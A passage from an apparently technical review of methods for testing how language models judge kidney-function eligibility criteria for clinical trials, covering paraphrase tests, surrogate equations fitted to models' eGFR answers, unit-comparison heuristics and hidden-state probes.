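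This looks like a reading problem, but longer criteria also tend to contain more conditions, exceptions and time limits, so the disagreement may come from their difficulty rather than their length. The team did not rewrite any criteria to test this. An experimenter could add irrelevant text to a short criterion, as the NLI4CT organisers did with definitions, and see whether disagreement rises. The finding also may not apply to kidney thresholds, because the team removed criteria that depended on biological samples, as the patient reports did not contain the data.

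A proposed check separates reading from calculation by having the model do each alone. The experimenter would give the model the reworded record and ask only for age, sex, weight and creatinine, then give it those four values in a plain table in a new conversation and ask for the verdict. If the model extracts the wrong values, it has failed at reading. If it extracts them correctly but misjudges the table, the error is in the formula, the arithmetic or the comparison with 50. The most informative result would be a model that does both parts correctly but still gets the reworded record wrong, because it can do the calculation but the wording has led it to do something else.

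### Rewordings that change the patient

These tests assume that rewording preserves the facts, but often it does not. In NLI4PR, one patient's amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) became "sclerosis" in the patient-language version. The trial required a diagnosis of ALS. Qwen accepted the patient when the description used medical language but rejected the reworded version, correctly reasoning that sclerosis need not mean ALS. The benchmark counted this as an error, although the answer was reasonable given the changed facts.

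Aguiar and colleagues had already given up on automatic rewriting because GPT-4o and Llama 3 sometimes dropped important details, including the patient's gender. If a rewrite left out patient A's sex, her clearance could be either 37 or 43, and no one could tell whether she met a kidney criterion with a threshold of 40.

One remedy is to strictly limit what a rewording can change. The benchmark in *GAPS* (2025) permits colloquial phrases such as "kidneys not great" for a reduced eGFR but forbids any change to numbers, named conditions or the limits on when a statement applies. The phrase is harmless as long as the eGFR value stays in the text. If it replaced an eGFR of 53, readers couldn't tell whether the patient was above or below a cutoff of 50.

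Clinicians can also check the finished items. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of triage advice, compared models only on cases where the clinicians' majority verdict stayed the same after the rewrite. This removed roughly 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the type of change. The study then recalculated the original accuracy on the remaining cases, so that both figures covered the same patients. Model accuracy still fell after rewording, usually by nearly as much as before the exclusions. For a criterion with a formula, an even stricter check is to recalculate the quantity from every reworded record, as in step 3 above.

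If a rewording drops a decisive fact, the correct answer is that the record does not contain enough information, and the test should offer that option. Models differ greatly in how often they use it. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared a decision model called JEV with Qwen Flash on questions about hospital notes. Of the questions that the notes could not answer, JEV recognised 56.3% and Qwen Flash 9.9%. A model like Qwen Flash might still give patient A the same verdict after her weight was dropped from the record, and a test that didn't check for missing facts would count that as stability.

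### Benchmark text seen in training

Public test sets can end up in the training data of later models. A model may then recall the expected label for a patient description instead of working it out, possibly even when the description has been lightly paraphrased. The NLI4CT organisers tried to prevent this by withholding the details of their rewordings until testing ended on 31 January 2024 and by leaving their own training set unaltered. This protected the competition, but the dataset has been public since then.

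New items are a more durable answer. In their 2025 study of clinical knowledge and reasoning, Jullien and colleagues wrote templates with slots for details such as the drug, dose and diagnosis, so anybody can generate new questions with the same structure. Kidney criteria suit this approach particularly well because a program can draw age, sex, weight and creatinine at random, discard implausible patients, and calculate the correct verdict for the rest. But a model can get used to the templates' phrasing, so the wording needs to vary as much as the numbers.

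The decisive change can also test for memorised answers. In this test, only the weight or the creatinine in a public patient description is altered, so that the correct verdict reverses. A model that has memorised the description and its label will tend to repeat the old verdict. A model that ignores the number for some other reason will tend to do the same, but making the same change in newly written descriptions helps distinguish the two. If the model reverses its verdict on the new descriptions but not on the public ones, memorisation is the more likely explanation.

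## Recovering the formula implied by a model's answers

Paraphrase tests can show that a model responds to a patient's facts, but not what rule it applies to them. One way to find the rule is to give the model descriptions of thousands of invented patients, record its answers and look for an equation that reproduces them. This is called surrogate modelling, because a simple equation stands in for the more complicated model. The method doesn't require access to hidden states, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

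Psychologists developed the approach to study people. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) traces much of this research to Hammond, who studied how individuals turn information into clinical judgements. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) proposed describing patients to a clinician only in numbers or categories, then fitting a weighted sum to the clinician's judgements. Hoffman also showed that the weights can mislead, with an example in which a fact the clinician may never have seen gets a weight of −0.57 because it correlates with a fact the clinician did use. Invented patients avoid this problem because the experimenter can draw age, body weight and creatinine independently.

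### The CKD-EPI equation as a sum

Han and colleagues applied the method to eGFR. They simulated 20,000 patients, each with an age, sex, creatinine level and race (White or Black), and asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for one estimate per patient. They described each patient in a single line, such as "58 year old White female, serum creatinine 0.8 mg/dL", and instructed the model to return only the eGFR, to two decimal places, so it could not write out a calculation.

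Like Cockcroft-Gault, the CKD-EPI equation becomes a sum on a logarithmic scale, so ordinary linear regression can fit it:

log eGFR = log μ + β₁ × log min(Scr/κ, 1) + β₂ × log max(Scr/κ, 1) + age × log γ + female × log δ + Black × log ε

"Female" and "Black" are 1 if they apply to the patient and 0 if they don't. The team kept κ at the equation's own values and estimated the rest:

- μ scales every estimate up or down.
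- β₁ and β₂ give the steepness of the fall in eGFR as creatinine rises, below and above κ. If they are equal, the effect of creatinine doesn't change at κ.
- γ is the factor for each year of age, so 0.99 means that the estimate falls by 1% a year.
- δ and ε multiply the estimate for women and for Black patients. A value of 1 means no adjustment.

The change of slope at the creatinine level κ helps identify CKD-EPI. According to the review *Kidney function estimation equations*, the equation's developers introduced this change to correct underestimates in healthy people. But Han and colleagues fixed κ in advance, so their regression could not have found a change of slope at another creatinine level.

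### What the fitted coefficients show

| Coefficient | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2021 equation | 2009 equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 156 | 137 | 178 | 142 | 141 |
| β₁, women | −0.380 | −0.856 | −0.274 | −0.241 | −0.329 |
| β₁, men | −0.390 | −0.677 | −0.495 | −0.302 | −0.411 |
| β₂ | −1.054 | −1.085 | −1.355 | −1.200 | −1.209 |
| γ, per year of age | 0.9919 | 0.9934 | 0.9894 | 0.9938 | 0.9929 |
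| δ, women | 1.187 | 1.054 | 1.056 | 1.012 | 1.018 |
| ε, Black patients | 1.153 | 1.227 | 1.008 | None | 1.159 |

All three models correctly lowered the estimate for higher creatinine and older age, but none matched either equation on every coefficient. If patient A, the 74-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL, is White, the fitted equations give her an eGFR of about 63 for GPT-4, 54 for Claude and 46 for Gemini, against 53 from the 2021 equation. She would meet a criterion of "eGFR of at least 50" with GPT-4 and Claude but not with Gemini. For patient B, the 30-year-old man, the fitted equations give 71 for GPT-4 and 65 for both Claude and Gemini, against 64 from the 2021 equation.

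GPT-4's high figure for patient A comes largely from the way it treats sex. For a woman and a man of the same age with the same creatinine above 0.9, the 2021 equation gives the woman a result 25% lower, while the equation fitted to GPT-4's answers gives her one only 9% lower. The coefficient δ doesn't show this directly, because most of the sex difference comes from the two values of κ.

The team focused mostly on the race multipliers. Medical consensus has rejected adjusting eGFR for race, yet estimates for Black patients were about 15% higher from GPT-4, about 23% higher from Claude and less than 1% higher from Gemini. With Claude's multiplier, a Black patient would get an estimate of 50 where a White patient with the same age, sex and creatinine would get 41. Omiye, Lester and colleagues had already asked four commercial models nine questions in *Large language models propagate race-based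 medicine* (2023), and some of the answers recommended race-adjusted eGFR. The multipliers also measure how much race changes the estimate when nobody has asked about the formula.

Han and colleagues suggest that Claude's multiplier may reflect a stronger racial bias than the 2009 equation contains. It may also reflect a different equation. *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* notes that the older MDRD equation adjusted for race too. Its commonly used multiplier was 1.212, close to Claude's 1.227. The MDRD equation applies one exponent to creatinine at every level, and Claude's two creatinine exponents are the closest together of the three models', particularly for women. This evidence is weak, but the team has published its simulated patients and the models' answers, so anyone could check how well the MDRD equation fits the same data.

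### Answers that do not follow a smooth curve

The fitted equations explained 84.0% to 95.7% of the variation in the answers, depending on the model. For a program that ran CKD-EPI, the figure would be almost 100%. The fitted equations also smooth out the clusters in the models' answers. Han and colleagues count this as an advantage, which is reasonable if the goal is stable predictions. But it is a drawback for finding out what the models do, because it hides signs of rounding or remembered values.

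The fit can also blend several equations into one. The paper gives three example answers for the 58-year-old White woman: 81.53, 85.35 and 81.27. The 2021 equation gives 85.35 for her. The 2009 equation gives 81.27, or 81.53 in a common version that rounds 141 × 1.018 to 144. The paper doesn't name the model behind these answers, and they may be illustrations rather than real output. If they are real, a model can apply different equations to the same patient on different occasions, and a regression over thousands of such answers would return an average of them that the model never used. One could check for this by subtracting each candidate equation's result from every answer. Many differences of zero would show that the model had used that equation some of the time.

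Another way to avoid clustered numbers is to ask models for comparisons instead. *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (2026) asks models to judge similarity and uses their answers to estimate how strongly they associate pairs of clinical variables. This would show whether a model links age to kidney function, but a correlation is not enough to recover an equation's coefficients.

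These results come from a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and an October 2024 version of Claude, and nobody appears to have repeated the eGFR fit on newer models. Studies of other tasks suggest that the multipliers may not carry over to those models. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that the evidence is mixed and varies with model generation. One study found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different treatment for patients of different race and gender. In another, which tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases, race and sex did not affect pain ratings or opioid recommendations.

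Anyone repeating the test would also have to switch off the model's reasoning, or run the test with and without it. Many current models generate a long chain of reasoning before their answer, so an instruction to return only a number no longer rules out a written calculation.

### The equal-clearance test

A screening system usually returns an eligibility decision rather than an eGFR, but regression can still help recover the formula. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), for example, used logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a choice, to estimate how the ethical value that models favoured in clinical cases depended on who was making the decision. A kidney criterion allows a more direct test because many different patients have the same clearance.

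Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* to test whether models learn the structure behind their data. A model that has learned this structure should treat two inputs alike if they correspond to the same underlying state, and should usually treat them differently if they correspond to different states. Both properties are necessary, for the same reason that a paraphrase test also needs a decisive change. Vafa and colleagues measured them by training models on many small datasets. The version proposed here measures the same properties using the verdicts of a fixed model, with creatinine clearance as the state.

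Suppose the criterion is "creatinine clearance of at least 50 mL/min by Cockcroft-Gault, using actual body weight". The experimenter invents women of different ages and weights and sets each woman's creatinine so that her clearance is about 45, which means they should all fail. Lowering each woman's creatinine until her clearance is about 55 should make them all pass. Each cell of the table lists the entry for 45 first, then the entry for 55.

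| Woman | Creatinine, mg/dL | Exact Cockcroft-Gault | Creatinine cutoff of 1.2 | Tally of age and creatinine | Exact 2021 CKD-EPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years, 50 kg | 1.31, 1.07 | Fails, meets | Fails, meets | Meets, meets | Meets, meets |
| 80 years, 60 kg | 0.94, 0.77 | Fails, meets | Meets, meets | Fails, meets | Meets, meets |
| 80 years, 90 kg | 1.42, 1.16 | Fails, meets | Fails, meets | Fails, fails | Fails, fails |
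| 40 years, 90 kg | 2.36, 1.93 | Fails, meets | Fails, fails | Fails, fails | Fails, fails |

A patient fails the tally if her age plus 50 times her creatinine exceeds 120. The last column compares the eGFR with 50 without first converting the eGFR to mL/min.

Only the exact Cockcroft-Gault calculation gives all four women the same verdict at each clearance and changes that verdict for all of them between the clearances. The creatinine cutoff wrongly passes the light 80-year-old, whose creatinine looks normal, and wrongly rejects the heavy 40-year-old. The tally ignores weight, so it is too lenient with the light 40-year-old and too strict with both heavy women.

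Accuracy alone would be misleading here. The creatinine cutoff gets six of the eight verdicts right and the tally gets five, but CKD-EPI, a real kidney calculation, gets only four. Its verdicts never change between the two clearances because it ignores weight and has a different cutoff. An experimenter who sees this pattern should repeat the test with patients who share the same eGFR.

Eight verdicts are also too few to identify the formula. A cruder rule, "reject if age plus 60 times creatinine minus weight exceeds 67", gets all eight right without calculating a clearance. When the same women have clearances of 48 and 52 instead of 45 and 55, this rule makes three mistakes. Patients this close to the threshold are harder for every model, though, because a 5% arithmetic error can change the verdict. The test therefore needs patients at several distances from the threshold, with a wide range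 of ages and weights.

### Finding the formula from the verdicts

A longer version of the test can recover the rule itself. The experimenter raises each woman's creatinine in small steps and notes the level at which the verdict changes. If the verdict varies between runs, the level to record is the one at which the model accepts her half the time. For an exact calculation, the four women in the table would switch at about 1.18, 0.85, 1.28 and 2.13 mg/dL. Rearranging Cockcroft-Gault gives the general rule:

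log(creatinine at the switch) = log(140 − age) + log(weight) − log(threshold) + a constant

The experimenter can fit this equation by regression across many patients and thresholds. A model that uses Cockcroft-Gault should have slopes close to 1 for (140 − age), 1 for weight and −1 for the threshold. A fixed creatinine cutoff gives slopes of 0. A rough tally of cues can give almost any slopes, but they will usually differ between groups of patients, such as light and heavy women.

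The thresholds should include unusual ones, such as 43 or 58, because a screening model might have learned to sort patients around common cutoffs such as 30 and 60 without computing a clearance that it could compare with 43. Vafa and colleagues found a similar limitation in models they trained on the board game Othello. When asked to reconstruct the board, the models recovered only enough of it for the task they had learned. Their reconstructions were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true board.

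### Why a good fit is not enough

An equation can predict judgements well without resembling the process behind them. Han and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of 20 risk factors to the models' estimates of cardiovascular risk, and it explained 68.3% to 87.6% of the variation. The team had chosen those factors from the medical literature, so presumably no such 20-term equation existed for the models to learn. Even a sum with badly chosen weights can predict well. In an example from *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, a sum that gave equal weight to students' test scores, grades and college selectivity correlated 0.48 with later faculty ratings, while the admissions committee's judgement correlated 0.19.

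A rule that nobody has tried may also fit better. For years, researchers found no good alternative to a weighted sum for modelling a well-known set of clinicians' judgements of mental disorder from personality test results. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* then reanalysed the data with models that included the spread of each patient's scores, and these fitted better.

Vafa and colleagues trained a small model on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law of gravitation. The same search did recover Newton's law from a comparison predictor that had the planets' true masses, positions and velocities.

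In a smaller experiment, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's path and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law was probably in the training data of all three models, so training on a formula did not guarantee that a model would use it. For kidney function, the equivalent check is to fit the equation separately to the model's answers for young and old patients, or for light and heavy ones. If the coefficients differ between groups, the model isn't using one formula throughout.

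A formula could fit a model's answers perfectly even if the model never calculates creatinine clearance. One model might calculate a clearance of 37 for patient A and compare it with the threshold of 50. Another might calculate the highest creatinine acceptable for a woman of her age and weight, about 0.81 mg/dL, and compare it with her 1.1. They would give the same answer for every patient and every threshold, although only the first calculates clearance. Hoffman defined a clinician's "mental process" as the mathematical relation between information and judgement, "nothing more", and by that definition the two models have the same process. Telling them apart requires evidence from their hidden states.

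## How models handle numbers, units and thresholds

Any eligibility decision based on a number ends in a comparison, whether the model compares a creatinine clearance with 50 or a serum creatinine with the highest acceptable value. Researchers have studied how models make this comparison internally, but with plain numbers, lengths and masses rather than patient data. Their results apply most directly to criteria simpler than a clearance threshold, such as "serum creatinine no higher than 1.5 mg/dL". *ELaPro, a LOINC-mapped core dataset for top laboratory procedures of eligibility screening* found that blood creatinine was the most frequent laboratory item in trial screening forms, with 1,817 occurrences compared with 758 for creatinine clearance.

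Suppose patient A's record gives her creatinine as 97 micromol/L. To judge this criterion exactly, a model has to:

1. read the numerals, 97 and 1.5;
2. read the units, micromol/L and mg/dL;
3. bring both values to one scale, here by dividing 97 by 88.4 to get about 1.1 mg/dL;
4. compare 1.1 with 1.5 and conclude that she meets the criterion.

A model that leaves out the conversion compares 97 with 1.5 and rejects her.

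### Reading and converting clinical values

Language models are usually better at finding a number in a clinical note than at comparing or combining numbers. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) tested 17 models on 1,624 questions about measurements in clinical notes. Most models retrieved a stated value correctly more than 85% of the time, but some scored below 15% on comparing or aggregating values. Accuracy also fell when the style of the notes changed.

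Converting creatinine from mmol/L to mg/dL is harder than converting centimetres to metres because the factor depends on the substance, so the model needs information about creatinine as well as the units. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* gives 1 mmol/L as 11.312 mg/dL for creatinine but 18 mg/dL for glucose.

*From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of errors in medical calculation, distinguishes between skipping a unit conversion, converting with the wrong factor or in the wrong direction, and misreading the unit's label. Its example of a skipped conversion is a creatinine of 134 micromol/L entered into a formula that requires mg/dL. If a model did this with patient A, Cockcroft-Gault would give a clearance of 0.4 mL/min, which is absurdly low but still leads to the right verdict against a threshold of 50. Patient B's clearance would come out at 1.1 instead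 of 97, so the mistake would show up only in his verdict.

### The size of a number in hidden states

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, studied how models compare numbers written in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One set predicted the logarithm of each number from the hidden state at its last token. In Mistral-7B, the median error was about 2.3% on synthetic questions that mixed the two notations, but 19.06% on numbers in scientific papers. An error of 19% could turn a creatinine of 1.1 into 0.92 or 1.31.

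According to the paper, the lower figure was possible only because the probes had overfitted to very specific prompt formats. A probe trained on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation (R² of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect prediction), and one trained on scientific notation did even worse on decimals (0.34). A probe trained on one style of lab report may therefore not work on another.

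Other probes used the hidden states at the end of the question to predict which number was larger. They were right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time, depending on the model, while the same models' stated answers were right 50% to 70% of the time. GPT-4.1, whose hidden states the team could not examine, answered 94% correctly. The smaller models' hidden states therefore contained information about the comparison that their answers often did not reflect.

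Part of this gap comes from the prompt. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, which was the correct answer in the prompt's worked example. When the team swapped the numbers in the example, Llama-2 always chose the first. Adding more examples removed this bias in both models, but the small models still performed at about chance on numbers within roughly 7% of each other. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version were correct on 75% to 85% of those close pairs.

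The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation, so if a record states a clearance in mL/min and the criterion uses the same unit, the comparison is probably not where a model would fail. However, Yuchi and colleagues did not test numbers with units, and patient A's creatinine needs both a number and a unit.

### Comparing quantities with units

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters and answered without writing out any reasoning. To measure how close each comparison was, the team defined the quantity margin:

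quantity margin = log(r₁) − log(r₂) + log(s₁) − log(s₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the numerals, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units relative to a base unit, and the logarithms are to base 10. A positive margin means the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numerals contribute +1.96 and the units contribute −2. The margin is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

Across 5,000 comparisons sorted by margin, accuracy was high when the margin was large and fell sharply as it approached zero. This held in every model and for both lengths and masses. Comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be less accurate than comparisons within one system. This pattern fits cue combination, because in many close comparisons the larger numeral has the smaller unit, so the two cues conflict. It also fits an exact conversion with small arithmetic errors, which would matter most in close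 comparisons too.

To separate these explanations, Sasaki and colleagues used surrogate models, as Han and colleagues did for eGFR. They measured each language model's preference for one quantity over the other from the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. They then tested which equations predicted that preference. The table gives R² for Qwen3-4B-Base on comparisons not used to fit the equations. "Close" means a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, meaning the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

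| Input to the equation | Metric lengths, all | Metric lengths, close | Metric and imperial lengths, close | Metric and imperial masses, close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 | −0.060 | 0.635 |
| Rough size of the numeral and unit differences | 0.836 | 0.749 | 0.303 | 0.591 |
| All the cues the team tried | 0.886 | 0.687 | 0.636 | 0.671 |
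| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 | −0.057 | 0.015 |
| True quantity margin | 0.690 | 0.022 | −0.057 | 0.010 |

For close metric lengths, two crude facts predicted the model's preference well: which numeral was larger and which unit was larger. This is strong evidence for cue combination, because these facts are almost no help in telling which of two nearly equal lengths in different units is larger. A model that compared the lengths exactly would have no reason to follow them.

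The 0.022 for the true margin is weaker evidence than it looks, because the equation fits a straight line to the margin. A model that converted units exactly and was equally confident on either side of zero would produce a step at zero, which a straight line would miss. The team tested the signs of the numeral and unit differences, but not the sign of the margin. When the two differences entered the equation as exact values rather than as signs or cutoffs, they reached only 0.063 on close comparisons.

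The two crude facts also failed for close comparisons of metric and imperial lengths, where they predicted worse than a constant would (R² below zero). A likely reason is that some of these units are nearly the same size. A metre is only about 9% longer than a yard, so knowing which unit is larger helps little. The full set of cues still predicted the preference fairly well (R² = 0.636).

### Moving the differences between runs

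A good prediction does not show that the model uses the cues, so the team also intervened on its hidden states. They used Distributed Alignment Search, a form of activation patching that first learns which part of a hidden state carries a chosen variable. They trained it to find one part for the numeral difference and one for the unit difference. Then they ran the model on one comparison, replaced the numeral part with that from a second comparison and the unit part with that from a third, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted.

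For example, the second comparison might supply a numeral difference of +1 and the third a unit difference of −3. The sum is −2, so the model should answer that the second quantity is larger. In Qwen3-4B-Base, with metric lengths, the answers matched such predictions in 88% to 94% of tests at the four layers the paper reports, compared with 50% by chance. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit. Interventions on two quantities converted to a common scale worked better than chance, but less well than interventions on the numeral and unit differences.

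This suggests that the model compares numerals and units separately, rather than first converting both quantities. The comparison could still be exact, because the predicted answer depends on the sum of the exact numeral and unit differences, which is the correct rule. The evidence that the model relies on crude cues comes from the surrogate equations. Sasaki and colleagues say that neither method identifies a unique mechanism.

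The account also applies only to short, direct answers. When a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons in text compared 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it wrote that 4.597 cm is 45.97 mm and chose correctly. It skipped the exact comparison only for an easy pair, writing instead that one length was tiny.

### A creatinine limit

Applying these results to patient A is an extrapolation, because the study used lengths and masses and had models pick the larger quantity, not judge eligibility. Her numeral difference is log 97 − log 1.5, or +1.81. The unit difference is −1.95, because 1 micromol/L of creatinine is 1/88.4 of 1 mg/dL. The two add up to a margin of −0.14, which is within the range where the models performed poorly on lengths.

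With a creatinine limit of 1.5 mg/dL, a margin between −0.2 and 0.2 covers values from about 84 to 210 micromol/L. Many other patients would also fall in this range, which includes people with normal kidneys and people with clearly impaired ones. Such close comparisons were a small part of those possible in the study, because its lengths ran from thousandths of a millimetre to thousands of kilometres.

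For almost any patient, the numeral in micromol/L is far larger than 1.5 and the unit is smaller than mg/dL, so a model that relied only on these two facts would give almost everyone the same verdict. A slightly finer rule, "reject if the numeral is more than 100 times the limit", would do surprisingly well because 100 is close to the conversion factor of 88.4. Its cutoff is 150 micromol/L, while the correct one is about 133. The rule misjudges only the patients between those values, so it would look almost perfect on a test set with few of them.

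### Where in the model the comparison happens

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how far apart the hidden states for different numbers, durations and distances are in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The spacing was close to logarithmic, so the hidden states for 10 and 20 should be about as far apart as those for 100 and 200. Weber's law describes a similar pattern in human perception, where the smallest noticeable change grows with the size of the stimulus.

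Cacioli then shifted the hidden states along the direction that represented size and compared the effect on the answers with that of random shifts. In Llama, the shift along the size direction had 4.07 times the effect of a random one at layer 5, but only 1.22 times at layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest. The model may therefore compare numbers at a different layer from the one where this pattern is clearest.

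The evidence for this is weak. Even at layer 5, the shift changed the probability of an answer by only 2.8 percentage points. The probe had 4,096 dimensions to fit 26 numbers, so many directions would have fit perfectly. In Mistral, the difference between an early layer (2.85) and a late one (2.29) was small.

Cacioli's results are consistent with the idea that models lack a common scale for different units. Hidden states for equal amounts in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less alike than those for different amounts in the same unit. Both models Cacioli tested also performed at chance when comparing durations or distances in mixed units. The models that Sasaki and colleagues tested did much better and were accurate when the margin was large, but the two studies used different models and question formats, and perhaps different margins. Cacioli planned to repeat the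 test with a single unit but did not, so the models may have failed either to convert the units or to compare the amounts.

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) traces how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two plain two-digit numbers. At layer 13, the hidden states for different numbers lie along a curve, but the model uses a straight direction in those states that tracks the number's size. An attention head, a component that carries information from one token to another, then copies the first number's size to the position of the second. Some neurons in layer 14 compare the two sizes only within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results into a nearly perfect signal of which number is larger.

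Hindupur and colleagues' finding partly fits the heuristics account, because the model builds its answer from many partial comparisons. Sasaki and colleagues also found that the information comes together at the second quantity. But in Hindupur and colleagues' experiment the partial comparisons add up to a rule that works across the whole range, whereas the cues for lengths leave systematic errors near the boundary.

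The difference may come from the tasks. The two-digit numbers had no units, always differed by at least 10 and never shared a first digit, so the task did not include comparisons as close as a clearance of 48 against a threshold of 50. Small models may compare plain numbers almost exactly and lose precision when a unit changes the scale, but nobody appears to have tested one model on both tasks with equally close pairs. Hindupur and colleagues also showed only that the mechanism is enough to change the answer, so the model may have other ways to reach it.

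### Borderline patients and unfamiliar units

As with clearance thresholds, patients near the limit are the most informative, especially if the same value appears in two units. The criterion in the test proposed below is still "creatinine no higher than 1.5 mg/dL".

| Creatinine in the record | Value in mg/dL | Exact comparison | Goes by the larger numeral | Goes by the larger unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
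| 97 micromol/L | 1.1 | Meets | Fails | Meets |
| 0.097 mmol/L | 1.1 | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| 141 micromol/L | 1.6 | Fails | Fails | Meets |
| 0.141 mmol/L | 1.6 | Fails | Meets | Fails |

Changing the unit reverses the answers from both crude rules, although the patient's creatinine stays the same. The model that rejects only numerals more than 100 times the limit also gets the third row wrong.

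Such units do occur in real records. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD* reports that data sources used up to six units for creatinine, including mmol/L, mg/L and g/L. Sometimes the unit cannot be recovered. *A pipeline to further enhance quality, integrity and reusability*, which cleaned UK hospital data, discarded creatinine values from 0.5 to 20 because they could have been errors or measurements in mg/dL. A test can also include "creatinine 1.1" without a unit, for which "not enough information" is a reasonable answer.

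A model may fail on an unfamiliar unit because it does not recall the conversion factor. The experimenter can check this by repeating the test with the factor in the prompt. If errors near the limit remain, their direction can suggest the cause. Arithmetic slips should produce both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, whereas a model that relies on the number without accounting for its unit should wrongly reject patients when the record uses micromol/L and wrongly accept them when it uses mmol/L.

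The test patients' values should not be exactly at the limit. Patient B's creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL just meets the criterion, but the same value converted to micromol/L and rounded to 133 converts back to 1.504 mg/dL and fails. Using values about 5% above or below the limit avoids this problem and still leaves the comparison difficult.

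## Reading a clinical quantity from hidden states

If a model works out patient A's creatinine clearance before it gives a verdict, its hidden states should encode a value of about 37 mL/min. Researchers look for such values mainly with probes and sparse autoencoders. The studies below used these tools on diagnoses, evidence grades, ages and countries. None looked for creatinine clearance in a model judging eligibility, so every kidney example here is a proposed experiment.

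### Fitting a probe

To train a probe that predicts creatinine clearance from hidden states, the experimenter would:

1. Invent several thousand patients, drawing age, sex, weight and creatinine independently, and calculate each clearance by Cockcroft-Gault.
2. Run the language model on each record and save the hidden state of one token at every layer.
3. Split the patients into a training group, a validation group and a test group.
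4. For each layer, fit a linear regression on the training group that predicts the logarithm of the clearance from the hidden state.
5. Pick the layer that does best on the validation group and report its accuracy on the test group.

The regression has this form:

predicted log clearance = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the hidden state, usually several thousand. Fitting sets the weights w and the constant b. With so many weights, a regression can fit a small training group perfectly by chance, so researchers usually add a penalty that keeps the weights small. The test group shows how much of the fit carries over to new patients.

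The choice of token matters too. The model can't compute a clearance until it has read all four facts, so the last token before the verdict is a good place to look for one. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, instead averaged the hidden states over a whole discharge note, because the last token mainly reflects the model's prediction of what comes next. Averaging works for identifying the topic of a long note, but for a calculation it mixes tokens from before the creatinine with tokens from after it.

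When the target is a category, such as a type of disease, the experimenter fits a classifier instead and usually reports the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random member of the category scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Why a readable clearance proves little

The logarithm of a Cockcroft-Gault clearance is a sum of terms for age, weight, creatinine and sex. If the model only copies these four facts to the last token, a different direction in the hidden state tracks each one. The probe can then add these directions together and predict the clearance accurately, even though the model never computed the sum. This is a realistic worry because Yuchi and colleagues could read the logarithms of plain numbers from hidden states. Age enters the sum as log(140 − age), but between ages 20 and 90, replacing this term with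 a linear function of age keeps the clearance within about 5% of the right value.

When a linear regression predicts a sum, its weights equal the sum of the weights from separate regressions for each term, as long as all of them use the same layer and penalty. A clearance probe therefore always combines probes for age, weight, creatinine and sex, whether or not the model computes clearance.

The probe's errors can still help show whether the model has computed the clearance. If the probe reads the age term, the weight and the creatinine with independent errors of 10% each, the clearance calculated from those readings will be off by about 17%. If the model had instead replaced the inputs with the finished clearance, the hidden state would no longer distinguish a heavy patient with high creatinine from a light one with low creatinine and the same clearance. The probe would then read each input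 poorly, but the errors would cancel when the readings are combined.

A moderately good score is even less informative. Suppose the invented patients' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 90, and their weights (40 to 120 kg) and creatinine (0.6 to 2.4 mg/dL) are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Creatinine alone then explains about 49% of the variation in log clearance, and adding weight raises this to about 79%. A probe could therefore reach an R² of 0.79 without using any information about age.

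### Controls for a kidney probe

The most useful control is a sham formula, which combines the same inputs in a way that has no clinical meaning. One candidate multiplies by creatinine where Cockcroft-Gault divides by it:

sham = (140 − age) × weight × creatinine ÷ 72, multiplied by 0.85 for women

This gives 45 for patient A and 218 for patient B. Across the invented patients above, the logarithms of the sham and the clearance vary by the same amount and are almost uncorrelated (about 0.02). There is no reason for a model to calculate the sham, so if a probe predicts it as accurately as the clearance, the hidden state may hold only the inputs. Clearly better accuracy for the clearance suggests that the model has combined the inputs.

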